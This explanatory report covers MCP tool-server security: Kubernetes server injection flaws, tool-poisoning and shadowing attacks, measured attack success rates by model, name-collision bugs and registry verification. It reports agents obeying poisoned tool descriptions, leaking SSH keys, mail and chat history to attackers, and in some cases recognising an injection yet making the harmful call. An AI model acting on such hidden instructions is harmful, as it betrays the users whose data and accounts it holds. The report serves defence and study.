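Some read-only modes fail even though the server checks every call. GitLab's *CVE-2025-59376* (2025) describes one in mcp-kubernetes-server, a separate project with a similar name. Operators could disable writing and deleting, but the server checked only the first word of a command for these actions, so a command that began harmlessly could go on to change the cluster.

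The server from the main case had a related problem. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-61459* (2026), versions before 3.9.0 checked each call for dangerous options but missed any that a caller had placed in fields meant for ordinary values. Cal OES's *CSIC Cyber Advisory Critical Argument Injection Vulnerability Contained Within MCP Server Kubernetes*, a warning from California's emergency services office, rates the flaw 9.8 on the older CVSS scale and says an attacker could use it to steal the server's credentials and take over the cluster.

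These are input-handling faults, which security engineers call injection. Developers fix a missing check by adding it to every route, but they fix an injection fault by parsing the request properly or by never building commands from text that a caller supplies. Injection faults also need different tests. A test that tries each forbidden tool would have passed on a version with the second injection fault, because the affected tools include kubectl_get, which a read-only client is allowed to call. The server would have correctly permitted the tool, but this particular call could have done more than read.

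An operator who upgraded to 3.6.0 in May to make the read-only setting work was therefore still exposed to the injection fault that OSV published in July. As of June 2026, Corgea listed five advisories for mcp-server-kubernetes. Only one concerned a missing check on calls, while at least three concerned injection.

### How common the fault is

Five advisories for four products show that the fault occurs in software people use, including software from a company with Google's resources. They don't show how common the fault is, because an advisory database doesn't record how many servers offer restrictions on individual tools or how many of those servers anyone has examined. The download figure for the Kubernetes server doesn't help much, since it includes people who never turned on any of the three settings and automated systems that fetch the same package repeatedly.

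The sample is also skewed. Researchers tend to examine popular open-source projects, where they can read the code. A company that builds a tool server for its own staff will usually fix a fault without publishing anything. An advisory of this kind also requires a restriction that the software claimed to enforce but didn't. If the Kubernetes project had offered no read-only mode, every client could have deleted things just as easily, and nobody would have reported a bypass. The NSA's observation that MCP implementations often fail to separate reading from writing covers some of the servers that such advisories miss, but it doesn't measure how common the problem is.

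All five advisories appeared within twelve weeks. Developers may have recently introduced many of these faults, or researchers may only have recently started looking for them. To tell which, someone would have to sample servers that have a documented restriction, list all of each server's tools from its code, and try the calls the restriction should block.

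## How can a tool's description redirect permissions the agent already has?

The Kubernetes server ran forbidden deletions because it never checked calls against the operator's settings. Tool poisoning can succeed even when a system checks every call, because the attacker needs only permitted calls. The attacker supplies a tool whose definition includes text that leads the model to misuse a different tool, one the user has already authorized.

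Suppose the user now lets the office agent send mail as well as read it, and asks it to email the Lisbon hotel invoice to the company's accountant. The currency converter is still connected, and its operator has added a passage to its description about where outgoing mail should go.

The host places the full description in the model's context as usual, though the user may see only the converter's name or a one-line summary. If the model treats the passage as a rule for handling mail, it proposes a send_mail call with the invoice attached and the operator's address as the recipient.

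A component that checks only whether the agent may use send_mail will allow the call, because the user gave permission to send mail and the scope doesn't specify a recipient. To catch the error, a component would have to compare the recipient with the user's request.

This attack only requires the converter's description to be in the agent's context. The agent never has to call the converter, so blocking calls to it would not help. Listing a tool therefore gives its supplier a chance to influence the agent's calls to every other tool.

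Researchers call this cross-server shadowing. The call reaches the right tool with the wrong arguments, unlike in a name collision, where it may reach the wrong tool. MCP uses a separate client for each server, but this doesn't prevent the attack. According to a blog post by Beurer-Kellner, one of the researchers who first demonstrated it, the model treats all the servers' descriptions as part of its instructions.

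OWASP lists tool poisoning third in its top ten risks for MCP, a list still in beta. OWASP's definition also covers compromised tools and their outputs, so a case it counts as tool poisoning may not involve a poisoned description.

### The demonstrations of April 2025

The name "tool poisoning" comes from *MCP Security Notification*, which the security company Invariant Labs published on 1 April 2025. The notification describes two experiments on Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent.

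In one attack, a malicious server offered a tool for adding two numbers. The tool's description led the agent to read the user's private SSH key, which can unlock other computers, and the kind of settings file that holds credentials for other servers. The agent then passed both to the tool as an extra argument. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but its dialog did not show the whole argument, so the call looked like simple addition.

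The other experiment resembled the invoice example. The researchers connected Cursor to a trusted mail server and a malicious one. The agent sent every email to the attacker, even when the user had named a different recipient, and disclosed the change only in the arguments of the tool call.

Beurer-Kellner ran the test server on the same machine as the editor. A program installed there could usually have opened the user's files directly, so the addition experiment understates the difference a description can make. A remote server has no such access, but if its description reaches the model, its operator may be able to use files and accounts that were otherwise inaccessible.

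Six days later, Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) described an attack on an agent connected to a trusted server for WhatsApp and a malicious server that offered a fact of the day. The malicious server showed a harmless tool description when the user approved it, then replaced the description on its second launch, a trick known as a rug pull. The new description led the agent to send the user's chat history to the attacker through WhatsApp. WhatsApp's encryption did not prevent this because the agent could already read the messages on the user's behalf. The agent never needed to call the fact tool. The confirmation dialog showed an unfamiliar phone number and only the beginning of the message.

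Invariant names Cursor and Anthropic's Claude Desktop as examples of hosts that someone could connect in this way. It shows runs only on Cursor, although some later papers credit it with demonstrating the attack on both.

Two days later, Invariant added an experiment with no malicious server. An attacker sent the user an ordinary WhatsApp message containing hostile instructions, and the agent leaked the user's contacts after reading it. This is prompt injection through a tool's output, so removing every untrusted server would not have stopped it. Invariant found this version slightly harder to carry out and suggested that models may give less weight to a tool's results than to its description.

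### Whose job it is to stop the attack

Invariant's posts record no replies from vendors. In a later paper, *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) say they sent five reports about poisoned descriptions and related weaknesses to four organizations, which rejected all five.

The maintainers of MCP's software development kit replied that hosts should protect users from changed tools by reviewing tool calls. LangChain, which makes a framework for building agents, answered that its library should pass on a server's information unchanged and was "not the appropriate place for any sort of validation". Microsoft, replying about the AutoGen framework, pointed out that the attacker must already control an MCP server and that AutoGen's documentation describes such servers as trusted. Deepset, which makes the Haystack framework, also expected users to vet their servers,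 but it agreed to explain the risk more clearly in its documentation.

These replies are partly right. A library can't know which servers a user has good reason to trust, and checking descriptions won't protect someone who installs a malicious program. But calling a server "trusted" doesn't specify what it is trusted with. The office agent's user trusted the converter with an amount in euros, not with the mailbox, and the framework can't express that difference when it puts both servers' text into one prompt. Review by the host also depends on what the host displays, and Cursor's dialogs in 2025 hid the part of the call that mattered.

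Microsoft treats the risk as serious in its own security advice, telling organizations in a 2026 post to review changes to tool descriptions as strictly as changes to an agent's system prompt, the standing instructions that its developer writes. The company's two positions are consistent, but together they leave the review to whoever deploys the agent.

### How often models obey a poisoned description

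Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) made the first large measurement of tool poisoning in *MCPTox*. They started with 45 working MCP servers that had 353 tools between them, wrote poisoned tools for each server with help from language models, and checked the results by hand. In each test, they gave a model the server's real tools, one poisoned tool and an ordinary request, then recorded which calls it proposed. They counted an attack as successful only if the model proposed to carry it out with one of the real tools. The abstract gives 1,348 test cases, but the paper's breakdown by type adds up to 1,497.

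Across 20 model settings, the attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average. They succeeded most often against OpenAI's o1-mini (72.8%) and least often against Alibaba's Qwen3-14b with its reasoning mode off (5.1%). Attacks that changed an argument in a call the user wanted, as in the invoice example, succeeded 46.7% of the time on average, compared with 26.7% for attacks that triggered an unrelated call during a related task. Wang and colleagues suggest that models are less likely to notice a changed argument because the tool still fits the user's request.

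Most failed attacks failed because the model ignored the poisoned text and did what the user had asked. Models rarely refused, and even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so in less than 3% of cases. More capable settings were often more vulnerable. With reasoning switched on, the attack success rate for Qwen3-32b rose from 23.7% to 58.5%, which Wang and colleagues attribute to a better ability to follow instructions, including the attacker's.

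Tests with hand-written descriptions may underestimate what a determined attacker could do. In *MCP-ITP*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced the original descriptions with machine-generated ones in 548 MCPTox cases where the agent never calls the poisoned tool. The attack success rate rose in all 12 model settings, and by more than ten percentage points in eight of them.

Li and colleagues' highest figure, 84.2% for GPT-3.5-turbo, warrants caution because they measured 48.2% for that model with the original descriptions, while Wang and colleagues had reported between 1.2% and 6.8% for the same type of attack. The two papers agree much better on o1-mini, whose rate rose from 59.5% to 82.9%, so that result is more reliable evidence of what machine-generated descriptions can achieve. Li and colleagues ran each setting only once.

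In July 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli ran the proposed calls and tested whether the software around the model makes a difference, which neither of the other two studies did. They used 18 models, 45 attack scenarios and 12 ways of connecting a model to tools (11 frameworks, plus OpenAI's API without a framework). They planted a secret in a file, connected each agent to an honest server and a malicious one, gave it a harmless task and logged everything that reached the attacker's address.

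The attack succeeded in 2,113 of the 9,215 runs that produced a verdict, or 22.9%. A second full set of runs gave almost the same rate. In 255 of the successes, or 2.8% of the 9,215 runs, the secret reached the attacker's address. That figure underestimates real leaks, because in another 1,067 cases the agent called a tool on the malicious server that was designed to record the call and send nothing on.

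None of the frameworks inspected descriptions before passing them to the model. Nine of the 12 configurations had average attack success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%, and the other three differed for reasons unrelated to inspection. Pydantic AI's rate was 16.6% because it rejects tools with duplicate names, which some of the attacks used. AG2's was 4.6% because it rarely completed the outgoing call that the model had proposed. The rate for smolagents, which presents tools to the model as program code, was 34.4%. Some models' rates varied widely even among the nine configurations with similar averages. Llama 4 Maverick's varied by 36.5 percentage points.

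The choice of model mattered more than the choice of framework:

| Model | Successful attacks | Scored runs | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2 | 465 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 530 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10 | 527 | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44 | 354 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77 | 530 | 14.5% |
| GLM-5 | 129 | 530 | 24.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 233 | 529 | 44.0% |
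| Amazon Nova Pro | 245 | 493 | 49.7% |

Shaikh and Montaruli's results are the newest of the three sets, but they don't cover Google's Gemini models or any model released after July 2026. Choosing Claude Fable 5 over Nova Pro appears to give a company far more protection than changing its framework. Every model faced the same scenarios, so the table doesn't show how either of these two models would respond to an attack written specifically for it.

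### Why the rates can't be compared

The averages of 36.5% in 2025 and 22.9% in 2026 depend on which models each study included, so the fall doesn't show that agents became safer. Five of the 18 models in the later study were versions of Claude, and three of those had rates below 2%.

The studies also defined success differently. Wang and colleagues treated a call to the attacker's own tool as a failed attack because it was not stealthy, but such calls made up half the successes in the later study. Shaikh and Montaruli counted 250 runs as resisted because Pydantic AI had rejected the malicious tool before it reached any model, which lowered their attack success rate. Some of their scenarios also placed the hostile text in a tool's results, while MCPTox used only descriptions.

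Results depend heavily on the set-up. Attacks on DeepSeek-R1, for example, succeeded 70.9% of the time in MCPTox and 3.6% of the time in the 2026 study. Different attacks may account for part of this gap. The model may also have seldom called tools in the later set-up, which would fit with its rate being identical in nine configurations. Shaikh and Montaruli didn't measure how often agents completed the same tasks without an attack, so we can't tell from their results whether a model resisted hostile instructions or did very little.

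Attacks don't transfer reliably between channels. When Wang and colleagues moved attacks written for tool results into tool descriptions, the success rate against Qwen3-8b with reasoning was 0.1%, compared with 41.8% for attacks written for descriptions. A low success rate may therefore reflect a badly adapted attack rather than a resistant model. *Labels Are Not Endpoints* (2026), a paper on the validity of such tests, adds that even a fully reproducible evaluation can report an outcome that its own labels partly define.

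### Descriptions that only influence the choice of tool

A description can also benefit the tool's supplier without containing any hostile instruction. Suppose the user has approved two currency converters for the office agent. One supplier describes only what its tool does, while the other describes its tool as the official and most accurate converter, suitable for every financial question. The model may choose the second because it has little besides the descriptions to base its choice on.

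Permission checks will not block either tool, since the user has authorized both. The user may still pay a higher fee, get a worse exchange rate or share spending data with a company they would not have chosen. This is more like advertising than a break-in, and some of it is unavoidable because descriptions are meant to help a model choose.

Li and colleagues tested requests that would normally lead a model to a particular legitimate tool. Qwen3-235b, with reasoning off, called a newly added tool instead in 43.6% of valid responses when they used the original MCPTox descriptions, and in 53.7% when they used machine-generated ones. They counted these as failed attacks because their goal was to misuse a legitimate tool, but a supplier who only wanted customers would count them as successes. Because the descriptions contained instructions as well as claims about the tool, the figures don't measure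 how much praise alone would sway a model.

If the choice of supplier matters, the most dependable remedy is to have the user or an administrator choose. For instance, a company could connect only one converter.

### What description scanning catches and misses

Software can scan each description before the model reads it and reject any that look suspicious. Shaikh and Montaruli built such a scanner, which checks for encoded content, unusual length and wording that resembles instructions. They tested it on the descriptions from their 45 scenarios and on 125 harmless ones from ten public servers.

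The scanner rejected 20 of the 45 scenarios (44%), all through its check for instruction-like wording. Some of the other 25 put the hostile text in places a description scanner doesn't check, such as a tool's results. The rest were worded or presented in ways that the three checks did not cover.

It also flagged nine of the harmless descriptions, or 7.2%. Six of these contained only instructions on when to use another tool on the same server, which is good practice. For example, the mail company might reasonably write in the description of send_mail that the agent should call read_mail first when replying to a message. A poisoned description can have the same form and differ only in its purpose.

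A false alarm rate of 7.2% is a bigger problem than it sounds, because most descriptions are presumably honest. If 100 descriptions in a directory of 100,000 were poisoned, a scanner with these rates would catch about 44 of them and flag about 7,200 honest ones. A reviewer would examine more than 160 honest descriptions for each poisoned one. A company with 50 approved tools would have a more manageable three or four descriptions to review.

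Detectors based on language models can assess meaning as well as wording, but their results vary widely. Li and colleagues tested two detection methods with o1-mini as the judge. The first flagged 17% of the hand-written poisoned tools and 1% of the machine-generated ones, while the second flagged 77% and 31%. The test didn't include honest tools, so the second method may also have raised more false alarms. Shaikh and Montaruli mention another detector, MindGuard, whose developers report precision of 94% to 99%. MindGuard needs access to the model's internals, which companies don't get when they use a model through a provider's interface.

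Scanning is still worth doing because it takes few resources and stops the crudest attacks. But passing a scan only means that the description matched none of the scanner's patterns, and a host that granted permission on that basis would make the system less safe.

### What model training achieves

Training seems able to make a large difference, judging by the results for Claude. In the 2026 study, the three newer Claude models had attack success rates below 2%, compared with 12.5% and 14.5% for the two older ones. Claude Opus 4.8 explicitly refused 223 times, citing the poisoned description, whereas refusals were rare for every model in MCPTox.

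Newer models are not always more resistant, however. Attacks succeeded 43.7% of the time against Mistral Large 3, about twice the rate for Mistral Large 2. Shaikh and Montaruli conclude that resistance depends mainly on how much effort each company puts into training for it. But they acknowledge that their scenarios came from published techniques, so a model that had seen similar attacks in training could do well on the test without being equally resistant to new ones.

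Like David C, they argue that a model can't tell a user's instruction from an identical one in a tool description by the text alone. A strict reading of this claim is hard to reconcile with a success rate of 0.4%. Models can evidently use the content of an instruction to judge it, since few legitimate converters need a user's private key. The argument is stronger when the hostile instruction looks like ordinary business. For example, a rule that copies of invoices go to a certain address could come from a company's finance department or from an attacker, and a model can't tell which from the wording alone.

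In four of its ten failures, Claude Sonnet 5 identified the text as a prompt injection and then made the harmful call anyway. A monitor that checked only for signs that the model had recognized the attack would have classed these four failures as safe.

In 68 runs with Claude Fable 5, the provider's content filter refused the request before the model produced any output. Shaikh and Montaruli excluded these runs from the success rate. The filter protected the secret but left the user's harmless task undone, so a malicious supplier could stop an agent from working just by being on its list. Shaikh and Montaruli didn't test how often the filter or the models would react this way to honest descriptions.

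Even a very low attack success rate is no substitute for a permission rule. At 0.4%, an attacker whose tool reached 10,000 agents might succeed with about 40, if each run resembled those in the test. A company's next model update could also raise or lower the rate, even if its tools stayed the same. A permission rule that checks an email's recipient would give the same result whatever the model had read.

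### Attacks outside the laboratory

Invariant's experiments and the three sets of measurements all used researchers' own accounts or planted data. Evidence from real attacks is much thinner.

Microsoft's 2026 post describes a finance team whose agent checks supplier invoices. A third-party server validates bank details, and an update to its description leads the agent to attach a summary of 30 unpaid invoices to a routine request. Every step is within the agent's permissions because the tool is approved, the database query uses the analyst's own access, and the request goes to a server on the company's allowed list. Microsoft therefore recommends "least agency" in addition to least privilege, meaning that an organization should limit what an agent may do without approval as well as what it can reach.

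The finance team is an illustrative example. Microsoft says that attackers used such techniques against enterprise agents in 2026, but it doesn't name any affected organization or say how many cases there were. Microsoft also recommends several of its own security products in the post.

Firmer evidence that criminals have tried tool poisoning comes from February 2026, when the security company Socket found malware in 19 packages on npm, a public library of JavaScript code. According to SC Media's *SANDWORM_MODE*, the malware installed its own MCP server on developers' machines and registered it with any of several AI coding assistants it found, including Claude Code and Cursor. The server's three tools had ordinary names, but their descriptions contained instructions for the assistant to collect passwords and keys.

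The malware wrote this server directly into the assistants' settings, so the developer never had to approve it. *Denying the Worm* (2026), by the security company CrowdStrike, explains that the assistants would then treat the server as a trusted source of tools. CrowdStrike examined 14 of the malware's behaviours and found that only two produced signals clear enough for customer alerts. The malware's activity looked much like that of coding assistants, which normally run commands, edit settings and contact outside services.

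Neither account reports that an assistant obeyed the poisoned descriptions, and Socket thought the attackers were probably still testing and developing the malware. The malware also stole credentials with ordinary code, so a stolen key would not show which method took it. The campaign confirms that attackers have distributed poisoned tool descriptions, but not that anyone lost data because a model followed one. To establish that, an investigator would need the exact description the model read and a record of the calls it made afterwards.

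## Which tool does a name refer to, and who decides?

The model selects a tool only by writing its name, and the host then matches that name to a server. If the match is wrong, the contents of the call, and sometimes the user's approval, go to a supplier the user never meant to involve. This differs from a poisoned description, which leads the agent to misuse the right tool.

### From a name to a server

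The host builds a lookup table as it merges its servers' tool lists. Each row links an identifier the model sees to one connection and to the server's own name for the tool. When the model proposes a call to send_mail, the host finds the matching row, and the client for that connection sends the server a tools/call request.

The servers can't detect an error in this table. If the currency converter also offers a tool called send_mail and the host picks the converter's row, the converter receives a valid request for a tool it has. The mail server receives nothing, so a permission check there can't prevent the mistake.

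Credentials limit the damage if the host keeps a separate token for each connection. The converter's operator would get the email and the attached invoice but not the mailbox token, and so couldn't send mail as the user. However, the converter could return a false confirmation that the email was sent, and the model would probably proceed as if it were true.

A name can lead to the wrong tool because two servers use the same name, because the host rewrites two different names into one, or because a person or model confuses two similar names. The host's developer can prevent the first two problems, but the third can occur even when the host routes every call correctly.

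### When two servers use the same name

The Model Context Protocol recommends only that tool names be unique within a server. Its example of a collision is two servers that each offer a tool called `search`. Developers tend to choose short, plain names, so collisions can easily happen without an attacker.

An accidental name collision can do more harm than a deliberate one, because both servers may hold real authority. Suppose the user connects a shopping-list server and lets the agent use its delete_item tool without asking. If the user's mail server also has a delete_item tool, and the host records approvals by tool name alone, the agent may then delete mail without asking, even though both suppliers described their tools honestly.

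The specification recommends, but does not require, that any client or gateway merging several lists distinguish tools that share a name, for instance by prefixing each name with a server identifier. The page on tools doesn't specify which tool gets the call if a collision remains. If the host keeps the newest entry, a new server can replace an existing tool. If it keeps the oldest, a hostile server that is added first can hold a name that a trusted server needs later. Rejecting duplicates, as the Pydantic AI framework does, avoids a silent substitution, but a hostile server could then cause errors just by copying names.

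The prefix also has to come from the right place. Each server declares a name for itself, and the specification advises clients not to rely on it for telling servers apart, because nothing guarantees that it is unique. Suppose the converter's operator copies the mail server's declared name as well as its tool name. A careful host would still have enough information to separate them:

| Information in the host | Mail server | Currency converter | Who chose it |
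|---|---|---|---|
| Address of the connection | The mail company's | The converter operator's | The user, when connecting |
| Label for the connection | mail | rates | The user |
| Server's declared name | Office Mail | Office Mail | The server's operator |
| Tool's declared name | send_mail | send_mail | The server's operator |
| Identifier the model sees | mail/send_mail | rates/send_mail | The host, using the user's label |

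The converter's operator can rename its tools at any time, but can't change rates/send_mail to mail/send_mail. If the host ties the user's approval to both the connection and the tool name, approval to send through the mail company doesn't extend to the converter.

If a confirmation dialog shows only the display title and icons that the supplier chose, the converter's tool can look exactly like the mail company's. Showing the user's own label for the connection would let the user tell the two apart.

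### The WeKnora collision

WeKnora is Tencent's open-source framework for searching and analysing documents, and its agents can use MCP tools. Before version 0.3.0, a malicious server could take over another server's tool, even though WeKnora already put a service name in front of each tool name, much like the format now suggested in the specification.

GitHub's *GHSA-67Q9-58VJ-32QX* (2026), the advisory on this vulnerability, traces the collision to two design choices. WeKnora joined the cleaned-up service and tool names with underscores into one identifier, and it allowed underscores within each name. The identifier therefore did not show where the service name ended and the tool name began. For example, a service called office with a tool called mail_send would get the identifier mcp_office_mail_send, and so would a service called office_mail with a tool called send.

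WeKnora then stored each tool under its identifier. If a second tool had the same identifier, it replaced the first without an error or warning. The software loaded services from newest to oldest, so the tool it kept came from the service the user had added first. A user who had just connected a trusted service might reasonably have expected it to take priority, but the sort order determined which tool was kept, and the software didn't ask the user to choose.

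A model that had been calling the trusted tool would keep using the same identifier, which now referred to the replacement. Any rule that allowed calls by identifier would have let those calls through. The advisory doesn't describe such a rule in WeKnora, but it does warn that an attacker could run tools with the user's privileges.

WeKnora also passed tool descriptions and results to the model unfiltered, so the replacement tool could return a prompt injection. The model might then use other tools, even ones whose names did not collide, to send its system prompt, the conversation or possibly credentials to the attacker.

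MITRE's *CVE-2026-30856* (2026) scores the vulnerability 5.9 out of 10 (medium). The score is based on an attack that is hard to arrange and needs some action by the user, but could expose a lot of confidential information. GitHub's entry describes an easier attack with a smaller leak and also rates it moderate. A moderate rating seems fair, since the user has to connect the malicious server first. CISA's assessment of 9 March, included in MITRE's record, notes a published proof of concept and classes the attack as not automatable. GitLab's *CVE-2026-30856* (2026) lists every version before 0.3.0 as affected and recommends upgrading.

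Developers can avoid this kind of collision by storing the server and the tool in separate fields. If they need a single string, they can use a separator that neither part may contain. MCP recommends only letters, digits, underscores, hyphens and dots in tool names, so the slash in the office agent's identifiers would work inside the host if the host also keeps slashes out of the server labels. If a model provider doesn't accept slashes, the host can give the model a short code and look up the matching server and tool itself.

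Other ways of rewriting names can cause the same fault. MCP recommends treating tool names as case-sensitive, so a host that lowercases them merges getUser with getuser. A host that cuts long names to a fixed length may merge two that differ only at the end. Developers can test for both faults by connecting two harmless servers whose tools have such names and checking which server receives each call.

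### Names that only look alike

Even if the host's table is correct, the user can connect the wrong server. Suppose a directory lists two servers with nearly identical names, and the user chooses an impostor instead of the mail company's server and labels it "mail". The host will then route every "mail" call to the impostor.

Li and Gao (2025), in *Toward Understanding Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, collected 67,057 servers from six registries and warned that users may be unable to tell look-alike names apart. The security company UpGuard describes a directory that displayed a malicious server beside genuine community contributions, with no visible difference and no warning. The server stole saved passwords, SSH keys and API credentials from people who ran it. Separating tool names inside the host would not have protected them, because the server was ordinary malware.

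Models can confuse names too. If one server offers send_mail and another offers send_email, the model has to choose between them using the names and descriptions the servers' suppliers wrote. The recommended character set for tool names removes one source of confusion by excluding letters from other alphabets that look the same as English ones. The specification sets no such limit on display titles, which people are more likely to read.

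### What a registry namespace verifies

The MCP project runs an official registry, still in preview, with backing from Anthropic, GitHub, Microsoft and the directory PulseMCP. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry* explains that the registry holds information about servers but not their code. Each entry gives a server's location, such as a package in a software library or an internet address, and how to start it. Each server's name begins with a namespace, and only someone who proves control of that namespace may publish in it.

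A publisher can prove control of a namespace through a GitHub account or a domain. If Alice logs in with GitHub, she may publish under io.github.alice. The owner of example.com can publish under com.example after placing a public key in the domain's DNS records or on its website. Model Context Protocol now requires anyone publishing in an organization's GitHub namespace to be an owner of the organization. Previously, any member could have published a server under the organization's name or overwritten an existing one.

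The registry also checks the link from the name to the software. Servers are often packaged as container images, and Model Context Protocol's *Package Types* requires each image to carry the same server name as its registry entry. This should stop a publisher from listing an image that belongs to someone else.

These checks help the office agent's user if the user knows the mail company's domain, because an entry in the matching namespace came from somebody who controlled that domain. A stranger could still open a GitHub account with a name resembling the company's and publish there. The registry would correctly confirm that the stranger controls the account, but it can't determine which company the user had in mind.

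A domain can also change owners. The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026) reported in October that the security company OX Security had found that some of the 15,465 servers it had indexed were on expired domains. Anyone who bought one of those domains could receive calls from hosts that still had the old address, and could also pass the registry's domain check.

Verifying who published a server doesn't verify what the server does. The registry's maintainers leave security scanning to the package registries that host the code and to the marketplaces that copy the registry's entries. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* tells users to "assume minimal-to-no moderation". The maintainers remove malware, spam, illegal content and servers that don't work, but keep servers with security vulnerabilities. When they remove an entry, they mark it as deleted and normally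 leave its data available, so each marketplace has to update its own copy.

Scanner scores are a poor guide to choosing a server. Schipper (2026), in *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts*, cites a July study in which existing scanners rated 96.89% of servers as risky, and the study found this signal unreliable. Schipper's own scanner puts 63% of servers in its lowest risk band. The two figures come from different scanners and different collections of servers, but a user choosing a mail server could get opposite advice depending on which score a marketplace displayed.

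A namespace also doesn't give anyone permission to call a tool. An administrator could sensibly use verified namespaces to decide which servers staff may connect, but would still need a rule for each tool.

### Faults in the registry's own checks

GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Modelcontextprotocol/Registry package* (2026) lists four faults in the registry itself in 2026, two of which weakened the connection between a name and its owner.

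One vulnerability affected publishers who log in through GitHub's automated build service. GCVE's *CVE-2026-44428* (2026) explains that every deployment of the registry software accepted identity tokens addressed to the same general audience, so an attacker who ran one deployment could take a token that a publisher had presented there and use it at another to publish under the victim's name. MCP's own authorization framework forbids such reuse for access tokens. Version 1.7.6 of the registry software fixed the vulnerability, and CISA's assessment in May recorded no exploitation.

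The other fault affected container images. If an outside library refused the registry's request because it had received too many, the registry accepted the entry without checking ownership. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-45781* (2026), a publisher could therefore attach their own name to an image they didn't control. The fault had a low severity score of 3.5. It let an attacker claim somebody else's software, which is less dangerous than publishing malicious software under somebody else's name. Version 1.7.9 fixed it.

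### A trial submission to eleven registries

OX Security tested how much registries check servers before listing them by submitting a stand-in for a malicious server to 11 registries, as part of a wider study of how MCP software starts local servers. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*, published in April 2026, reports that nine accepted it. The announcement calls the entry a "malicious trial balloon", but Computing's *Flaw in Anthropic’s MCP putting 200k servers at risk, researchers claim* clarifies that it was harmless.

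OX Security's *The MCP Supply Chain Risk* adds that the nine accepted the entry without review and that only GitHub's managed registry blocked it. That accounts for ten of the eleven, and the summary doesn't explain what happened at the other.

The result is good evidence that a listing at most of these registries gave users very little information about a server in early 2026. It doesn't show how many people would have installed the entry, or how quickly a registry would have removed a harmful one after a complaint. It also doesn't show how registries handle look-alike names, because OX reports whether they accepted a server, not whether they compared its name with others.

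OX sells security products, including protections it released after this research. It recommends that users install only from verified sources such as GitHub's registry. Readers could easily confuse that registry with the official MCP Registry, which GitHub also backs but whose operators promise very little moderation.

Reviewing every server leaves users with far fewer to choose from. When UpGuard counted, GitHub's registry had 57 entries, while the community marketplace Smithery had more than 3,500 servers. Only 8% of the 847 Smithery servers UpGuard sampled had a badge identifying an official vendor. Many of the rest may be good servers from independent developers, but a user looking for the mail company's server would have to identify it some other way.

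### The same problem with software packages

Package registries have dealt with misleading names for much longer. npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python don't let two packages share exactly the same name, but someone can register a name one typing error away from a popular package's, which security researchers call typosquatting. No authority allocates tool names in MCP, so exact duplicates are normal and each host has to decide which tool a name refers to. A developer usually looks up a package name when installing it, whereas a host looks up a tool name every time the model makes a call.

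Language models have led to a newer variant called slopsquatting, in which someone registers a plausible package name that a model invented, hoping people will follow the model's advice. *Slopsquatting for the common good*, a thread on Python's discussion forum, discusses an effort to protect names made of "mcp-" and a noun before attackers could exploit them. One reply argued that developers who rely on models, not PyPI, are responsible for the names the models invent. Another recommended asking PyPI's administrators to prohibit the names.

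The official MCP Registry's namespaces help a user who starts from a registry entry and follows it to the package. They offer little protection when a user asks a coding assistant to install a mail server and the assistant makes up a package name and installs whatever it finds under that name, because the assistant never goes through the registry's checks.

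## What does a person approve, and does it still hold after the tool changes?

Even if every name leads to the right server, the user's approval may not cover what the agent does next. Hosts ask for approval at different moments and record the answers in different ways. A host may also keep applying an old answer after the supplier changes the tool.

### Four approvals

A user can approve installing a server, showing its tools to the model, letting the agent use a tool in general, or making one particular call. In the office agent, these approvals cover very different things:

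| Approval | What the user sees | What nobody has checked |
|---|---|---|
| Install the converter's server | For a local server, the command that starts it; for a remote one, its address and perhaps a sign-in page | What the program does, and which tools its operator will list later |
| Show its tools to the model | Often only the tools' names or short summaries | The full descriptions, which the model reads |
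| Allow send_mail in general | The tool's name and an option such as "always allow" | Every later recipient and attachment, and any later change to the tool |
| Allow one send_mail call | The recipient, text and attachment, if the host shows all the arguments | What the server does with them |

Interfaces often merge these approvals. A user who clicks a button to add the converter may install the server and expose all its tools in the same step. A user who ticks "always allow" while looking at one harmless email gives general permission based on that one example.

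MCP's guidance is strictest about installing local servers. Some hosts offered one-click installation, which let an attacker hide a harmful command behind a link. An MCP proposal, now final, requires clients to display the exact command and get explicit consent before they install or run a local server, as Auth0 explains. But a command usually only identifies a program. Many users would recognize little more than the program's name, though a developer could find and read its code.

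Showing a tool to the model should be a separate decision because a poisoned description can manipulate the model even if it never calls the tool. The specification recommends that applications make clear which tools the model can see. A host could follow this recommendation by listing only the tools' names, without showing users the descriptions.

A general permission can be much broader than it looks. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code, its coding agent, had written a standing rule that allowed some shell commands. By Anthropic's count, 5% allowed every command and another 43% allowed an interpreter for a programming language such as Python. Anthropic considers these two permissions almost equivalent, since a Python program can do nearly anything that a shell command can.

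Users have the most information when they approve a single call. If the host shows the arguments, as the specification recommends, the user can see that a call to the converter contains only an amount and a currency. The user still can't see whether the converter's operator stores the amount or passes it to someone else.

### Hints about what a tool does

Hosts could ask fewer questions if they knew which tools were harmless. MCP therefore lets a supplier attach four behaviour hints to a tool's definition, as part of what the specification calls annotations. In a March 2026 post, the Model Context Protocol maintainers explain what the hints mean and how a client might use them:

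| Hint | What it describes | Value if the supplier omits it | Possible use |
|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | Whether the tool leaves its environment unchanged | No | Skip the confirmation prompt for a read-only tool |
| destructiveHint | Whether its changes may destroy something | Yes | Warn the user before the call |
| idempotentHint | Whether repeating the same call is safe | No | Retry after a failure |
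| openWorldHint | Whether the tool deals with outside parties or content | Yes | Treat its output as a possible source of hostile text |

The defaults are cautious. If the mail company leaves out all four hints, a client should assume that even read_mail might delete something. But many servers leave the hints out, and clients differ in how strictly they apply the defaults.

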